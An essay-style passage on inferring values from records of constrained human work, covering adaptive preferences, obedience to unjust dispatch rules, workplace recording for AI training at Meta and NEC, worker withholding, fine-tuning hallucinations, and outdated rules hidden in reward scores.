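An observer who discounts Ruth's preference is claiming to know her mind better than she does. The same observer might discount Mei's, since both women turned against a job they couldn't have. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing, and it makes the person's own appraisal the test.

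That test protects Mei, but a constraint can also shape how a person appraises her own desires. Colburn discusses a case from Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman raised to be obedient to her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes and wants to lose that reluctance. If she reflects, she will side with obedience. Colburn adds that her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society with few options for independent women.

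Some theories hold that people are autonomous only if their social conditions meet a moral standard. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) argues that this stricter test has perverse results when autonomy is supposed to limit paternalism. If only autonomous choices deserve protection from interference, the people in the worst conditions get the least protection.

Nussbaum's partial answer is to aim for capability instead of functioning, which means giving people an option they may decline. The hospital could open the post to all three nurses, explain that the rule is gone and accept a refusal from any of them. It would not have to decide whether Ruth's dislike of paperwork is genuine. But if the hospital has only one place on its management course, it has to judge who wants the job before anyone has tried it.

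### Conduct under old or unjust rules

Even a sincere, freely formed value may not last. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lists several causes of change that economists have identified, including habit, satiation, maturation, conditioning and social influence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that the most recent values should take priority. Later preferences are better informed if people have only learned more about what they wanted all along, but they are no more informed or rational than earlier ones if people's values have drifted or gone through a transformation. If a dispatcher who once took care to reassure frightened callers no longer sees the point after years of pressure to keep calls short, the older rows in the log may be the better guide.

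When a rule was unjust, it is unclear whether obedience shows an expert's values at all. Suppose an ambulance service once required dispatchers to serve paying subscribers first and dismissed anyone who refused. Suppose also that dispatchers who approved of the rule followed it in 99% of cases and those who opposed it in 90%. One act of obedience is then only weak evidence of approval, favouring it by $0.99/0.90 = 1.1$ to 1, while one breach favours opposition by $0.10/0.01 = 10$ to 1.

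If a dispatcher who needs the job decides once to follow the rule and then follows it every day, the hundredth obedient decision adds almost no evidence of approval to the first. An analyst who treats 100 such decisions as independent would instead multiply the 1.1 by itself a hundred times and put the odds that the dispatcher approved at almost 14,000 to 1.

Past behaviour is more informative about values where the rule left a choice. If the dispatcher consistently sent help to the sickest subscriber first, that is evidence of concern for medical need, whatever the dispatcher thought of subscriptions. Secretly breaking the rule would be even stronger evidence, but the log may not show it. If a dispatcher recorded uninsured patients as subscribers to get them an ambulance, the log would look as if the dispatcher had followed the rule.

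Some dispatchers may have sincerely believed that subscribers deserved priority. If so, their conduct is good evidence of what they valued. But someone still has to decide whether a system should serve that value today, and a record of what the dispatchers did can't show whether they were right.

### Other evidence of what people value

Other kinds of evidence can separate the three nurses, at least in part. The table shows what each kind might reveal.

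| Evidence | Ines (still wants the job) | Ruth (stopped wanting it) | Mei (rejected it on reflection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms from the years of the rule | No application | No application | No application |
| Stated reasons | Would like the job | Too much paperwork | Prefers patients |
| Protest against the rule | Possible | Unlikely | Possible, for others' sake |
| Choice after the rule ends | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
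| Reflection on the rule's influence | Still wants it | May reconsider | Still declines |

Stated reasons are quick to collect, but people may hide the truth, as some Australian nurses did when they denied workarounds that researchers had watched them use. People may also be sincerely mistaken. The fox believes that the grapes are sour, and Ruth's answer sounds as reasonable as Mei's. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people judge their own values.

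Protest is convincing because it is risky, so few people do it without a strong reason. The same risk keeps people quiet, so we can infer little from their silence. A nurse who can't risk losing her job may want the post as much as Ines does and never complain. A protest also doesn't necessarily express a personal wish, since Mei might sign a petition against the rule because she thinks it is unfair to her colleagues.

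The choices people make after the rule ends come closest to a direct test. They would identify Ines but wouldn't distinguish Ruth from Mei. Early results can also mislead, because people may need time to believe that the change is real. The cooling plant's operators stayed on medium for months after their permit ended, and nurses may be similarly slow to respond. Ines might also not apply if the post requires management experience that the rule kept her from getting.

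Reflective endorsement is the only evidence in the table that might distinguish Ruth from Mei, because to give it they have to consider how the rule affected what they want. Collecting it is slow, and whoever leads the discussion can influence the result. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Friedman's example of the obedient wife shows that the constraint can also shape what people endorse on reflection.

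Combining several kinds of evidence helps most when they would go wrong for different reasons. If Ruth fears her manager, she may say she doesn't want the job and not apply for it because of the same fear, so her not applying doesn't confirm what she says. A few months as acting manager, with a guaranteed return to her old shifts, would show her what the work is like. If she still turned the job down after that, and told someone outside the hospital that she didn't want it, we would have much better reason to believe her.

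## Training AI on recordings of human work

Hospitals and ambulance services kept their logs for their own purposes, and machine-learning engineers found them later. Some AI companies now record people at work to train models. These companies could also record the constraints and reasons that older logs leave out, but so far they have mostly recorded actions, screens and finished documents.

### What companies record

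In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work apps and websites, and to take occasional snapshots of the screen. Paul and Horwitz (2026), who reported on internal memos for Reuters, write that Meta wants to build agents that do office work on their own, and that its models still had trouble with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

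For dropdown menus, such a recording may be better than the dispatcher's log, because a snapshot taken while the menu is open shows the options the software offered. But snapshots are taken only occasionally, and they don't show why the employee chose one option over another. An employee who picks the slowest of three delivery options may be following a spending freeze that a manager announced in a meeting.

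Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* adds that employees could not opt out on their work laptops, that the approved apps included Gmail, and that privacy law kept Meta from using the tool in Europe. In the same week, Meta confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Employees were therefore recorded while they feared losing their jobs, which may have changed how they worked.

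In June, Meta let employees pause the recording of their work for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). This protects privacy, but it will leave the recordings with few examples of the tasks that need the most care, such as handling passwords or immigration documents.

Later that month, Meta paused the whole programme. Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reports that the programme had exposed sensitive data to the entire company. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap it. In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta said taking part would be optional if it came back. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found no further change by late October. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings,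 so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were.

Other companies collect finished work. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, mentions reports that OpenAI asked contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing anything confidential. These files don't show the steps that produced them. They also reflect the rules of many former employers, and OpenAI has no easy way to find out what those rules were. If a client's lawyers once banned prices from a slide deck, a model trained on that deck may learn to leave prices out of similar ones.

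Much more material of this kind already exists. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which 75% of US firms said they use monitoring tools to collect data on their workers. AI developers train customer service models on calls that companies recorded "for quality assurance", and NYU trained a medical model on ten years of its doctors' and nurses' notes. Medical practice can change a lot in ten years, as it has in sepsis care.

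In *Automation's appetite for human traces*, Oderinwale argues that a useful recording needs the right level of detail and enough information to infer the person's intent. Keystrokes are very detailed but reveal little about intent. Asking experts to explain themselves helps only partly, in Oderinwale's view, because their explanations are incomplete reconstructions of the judgement they used.

### An agent that watches its user

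cotomi Act, a system from the Japanese company NEC, tries to turn recordings into written knowledge. Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026), in *cotomi Act*, describe a browser extension that, with the user's consent, records actions on websites, switches between tabs and periodic screenshots. A language model then processes the recording:

1. It divides the recording into episodes, each covering one task.
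2. It summarises what was on the screen, what the user did and what changed.
3. It combines the summaries into a task board, a timeline and a wiki of the organisation's rules and habits, such as who approves what and which suppliers staff prefer.

The agent searches these pages when it needs them, and the user can correct them, so a lapsed rule is much easier to remove than it would be from a trained network. If the wiki has a rule to order laptops from one supplier, and the contract with that supplier has ended, somebody can delete the line, but they have to notice it first. The page may list a "preferred supplier" without mentioning the contract, because the system inferred the rule from what people did. Watching staff for longer won't reveal the change if they keep using the old supplier out of habit.

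Oyamada and colleagues tested the agent on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. The agent completed 80.4% of the 179 tasks that people had also tried, and the people completed 78.2%, a difference of about four tasks. The test did not measure learning by watching, because the tasks come with full instructions and the agent had no recordings of users to draw on.

A second test did use the recordings. It was run on WorkArena-L1, which has six kinds of routine office task, such as filtering records and ordering from a catalogue. With no recorded knowledge, the agent succeeded about 51% of the time. Its success rate rose by up to 10 percentage points as it gained access to knowledge about more kinds of task. The largest reported gain was in catalogue orders, where 48 scripts distilled from the recordings raised the success rate from about 75% to 99%.

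Full recordings gave the best results when they covered most kinds of task, but they lowered the overall success rate by 2 points when they covered only one. Summaries and step-by-step scripts never lowered it. The drop may have occurred because full recordings can include many details specific to one occasion, but the experiment did not establish this.

For this test, Oyamada and colleagues used successful runs by agents in place of recordings of humans. They point out that real recordings would also contain failures, interruptions and detours. Real recordings would contain workarounds too. The test also had no lapsed constraints, since the agent used the scripts in the same kind of environment they came from.

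### Workers who hold back

People may work differently once they know what a recording is for. Cullen and colleagues studied this in early 2025 with 1,039 full-time US workers from the survey platform Prolific. Each worker watched one of two versions of a two-minute video about AI in the workplace. Both described the same AI abilities, but only one explained that AI systems can learn them from recordings of employees.

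Workers who saw that explanation were more likely to say they would refuse to demonstrate their skills on camera, document their work in detail, accept more monitoring or share work-related messages and AI prompts from personal accounts. An index of these refusals was 35% higher than in the control group. These workers were also more likely to say they would work more slowly or avoid monitored systems, but that difference was not statistically significant.

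People's statements about what they would do for an employer are weak evidence, so Cullen and colleagues also asked about the survey answers that participants really sold. In the 2025 draft, the explanation made workers only about 3% less willing to let an AI developer use their answers. The effect was much larger in the March 2026 version, which Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises. In that version, 971 participants could accept a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Of those who had learned that AI could be trained on such data, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others.

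With groups of about 485, a gap of 16 points is more than five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary jobs, because someone who can easily refuse $10 for survey data may lose a promotion by refusing a manager.

Cullen and colleagues explain the behaviour with a model of two periods. An employee who could produce $\theta$ reveals an amount $k$ of what they know in the first period, and the employer uses it to train an AI that can produce $\alpha(k)$ alone. In the second period, the two sides bargain over what the employee adds, and the wage is

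$$w_2 = \gamma \max(\theta - \alpha(k),\, 0),$$

where $\gamma$ is the employee's share. Take $\theta = 10$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and an AI that reproduces 60% of whatever the employee reveals. If the employee reveals everything, the later wage is $0.5 \times (10 - 6) = 2$. Revealing only half raises it to 3.5. If the two periods count equally, holding back half is worthwhile as long as the effort of hiding it costs less than 1.5. The employer gets half the output in the first period and a worse AI in the second.

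The effect on the log depends on who refuses to participate. Suppose 30% of a company's support agents are experts who solve 80% of difficult cases, and the rest solve 50%. If the refusal rate rises from 25% to 41% in both groups, the log shrinks by about a fifth, but its average success rate stays at 59%. If the whole increase comes from the experts, their share of the participants falls from 30% to 11%, and the success rate drops to about 53%. The institute suggests that the people with the most valuable expertise may be the most aware of what they are giving away, but the published figures don't show whether they refuse more often.

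It is easier to tell that recordings leave out some people than that they leave out the reasons for what people did. Caixin Global (2026) describes a Chinese tool called "anti-distillation.skill", which rewrites an employee's documents for the company, replacing the main insights with "correct but useless nonsense", while the employee keeps the original. A check for false statements would not flag the rewritten version. Similarly, if an engineer discusses a fault on a private phone and then fixes it on a monitored computer, the recording shows the right repair but not how the engineer found the fault. More recording of the same kind will not recover this unlogged knowledge.

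Paying people for their data might help. About 70% of the workers who learned about AI training liked the idea of owning and selling their work data. In Cullen and colleagues' model, individual ownership removes the reason to hold back, but it can leave workers worse off. If two employees know the same things, the employer needs data from only one of them, so neither can ask for much. Joint ownership solves this problem in the model, because the employer gets nothing unless it reaches an agreement with the whole group. The model leaves out conflicts within the group.

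Evidence from factories may soon be available. In *The Price of Obsolescence*, a trial registered in August 2026, Chhina and K (2026) plan to ask 600 to 700 workers in the Delhi area how much extra pay they would want to wear a head-mounted camera. Only some of the workers will learn that the footage will train a machine that could replace them. The offers are hypothetical, so the trial will measure the pay workers say they would want, not how they behave on camera.

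### When the writer knows more than the model

Developers also train language models on answers that people have written for that purpose. A writer may know facts that the model doesn't, and an expert who knows the answer never demonstrates how to say "I don't know". Suppose an expert confidently answers every question in a set, but the model can recall only 60% of the answers. If the model imitated the expert's manner perfectly, it would answer every question too, and up to 40% of its answers would be made up. Similarly, in the tiger problem, the expert never listened at the doors because they already knew where the tiger was.

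Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They checked which facts a model could already recall, then trained copies of it on question-and-answer sets with different shares of new facts. The copies learned the new facts much more slowly than the ones the model could already recall. As the copies learned the new facts, they made more mistakes on other questions, including ones the original model could answer. Stopping the training early avoided much of the harm, because the copies had learned few of the new facts by then.

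In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Katie Kang and colleagues found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. This suggests that if the developer replaces the expert's answer with "I don't know" wherever the model lacks the knowledge, the model will learn to give that reply to other unfamiliar questions.

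The correct label therefore depends on the model as well as the question, and it can go out of date. If a developer trains a model to admit ignorance and later connects it to a search engine, the constraint that justified the training examples no longer holds. The model should now look up answers to unfamiliar questions, but the old examples still train it to say it doesn't know.

### Learning from results after imitation

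Many AI developers would reply that imitation is only the first stage of training. Once a model can do a task passably, they train it further by rewarding good results on its own attempts. It can then drop the demonstrators' mistakes and learn to do things they were not allowed to do.

Starting from recordings of human work has worked very well in some fields. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict experts' moves from recorded games, then improved by playing against itself. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose only once in 10,000 times, so a program that only imitated human players would almost never have played it.

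Language models can improve in the same way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that had learned from human text but had received no further training on worked solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the model problems and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. The model's success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Practice of this kind needs an outcome that a program or person can check, and trials that do no harm. Go and mathematics have both, but office work has them less often, so companies build artificial workplaces. Oderinwale describes how Mechanize, a company that wants to automate software engineering, turns real programming problems into tasks that a computer can grade. In one example of the skills involved, a program that collects apartment listings stops finding any, without showing an error, because the website has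 blocked it for making too many requests. A model that can practise on a copy of the website may learn to space out its requests, since it is rewarded only if new listings arrive.

The learner must also come across the better method at least occasionally. If success requires three unusual steps, and the clone takes each one 1% of the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. That many attempts may be practical in a simulator, but not on an ambulance service's phone line. Demonstrations help because they bring the learner close enough to success for practice to work.

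In sepsis treatment, survival is easy to check, but a program can't safely learn by trial and error. A doctor can't let it try doses at random, and nobody has a simulator that reliably predicts how a patient will respond.

### When the score contains the old rule

Even with unlimited safe practice, a learner will still follow an old constraint if it is part of the score. Suppose the cooling plant's owner builds a perfect simulator that includes the high setting, but the scoring program, written while the noise permit was in force, subtracts 6 for every day on high. High then scores $9 - 6 = 3$ and medium scores 5, so the learner correctly concludes that medium gets the better score, and more practice makes it more certain.

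Old constraints can enter a score in less obvious ways:

- The grader compares the result with what an expert did. A better solution that looks different from the expert's loses points.
- A test preserves an old fault. In the purchasing system that could not issue an order for zero dollars, a test might still reject any order without a price. The agent would learn to enter five dollars, as the staff did.
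- The measure stands for something that used to be scarce. A call centre with too few telephone lines may have rewarded short calls, and an agent that can answer every caller at once has no such reason to hurry.
- A model trained on experts' past ratings gives the score. The experts may have marked down anything that broke the rules of the time.

The practice environment can also be out of date even when the score is fine. If the apartment website has since dropped its request limit, an agent that practised on an old copy will keep waiting between requests for no reason.

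An engineer can look for these problems by checking what score the best newly permitted action would get. At the plant, the engineer needs only one run on high to see that the score is 3, and one look at the scoring program to find the 6. This check only works for someone who knows that high is now allowed and has some idea of what it is worth.

### What to store with each action

A recorder that already captures every click could also store much of the missing information at little extra cost. The table shows what it might add to the row for the dispatcher who sent unit 7 to a patient with chest pain although unit 3 was nearer.

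| Addition | Example | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Options open | Units 3 and 7 free, but the software blocks unit 3 | Copy the list from the dispatch software |
| Rule in force | Dispatch rules, version 12 | Add the version number automatically |
| Expert's reason | "Outside district" | Ask the dispatcher to pick from a short list |
| Date of each change | District rule ends on 1 March | Write one line whenever a rule or tool changes |

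The recorded options should include those the software greys out or hides, along with the reason, if the software has one. This would distinguish banned options from those the dispatcher could have used but didn't. It would still miss informal limits, such as a supervisor who gets angry when anyone sends unit 3.

Rules and their dates take up very little storage, because the full text of each version is stored only once. They also let an engineer find every row that a repealed rule may have affected. The list of changes should also cover tools, staffing and incentives, since a new compressor or the end of a fine can make old decisions just as misleading as a repealed rule can.

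Giving reasons takes up the expert's time, so it makes sense to ask only about surprising decisions. If a dispatcher handles 50 calls in a shift and passes over the nearest unit on five of them, a five-second question each time takes 25 seconds. Asking right away is better than asking at the end of the shift, when the dispatcher knows how the calls turned out. The list of reasons needs an "other" box, or dispatchers will work around the form by choosing a wrong reason, such as "outside district" for a unit with a flat tyre.

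An expert's stated reason is only evidence of why they made a choice. They may not know exactly why, and if they expect their answers to train a replacement, they have a motive to write something correct but useless. Stated reasons can also be more sensitive than clicks, because they may include a patient's illness or a colleague's mistake. After Meta's leak, employees would have good grounds to ask who can read what they write. A company could begin with the versions and dates, which describe the workplace and reveal nothing about the individual worker.
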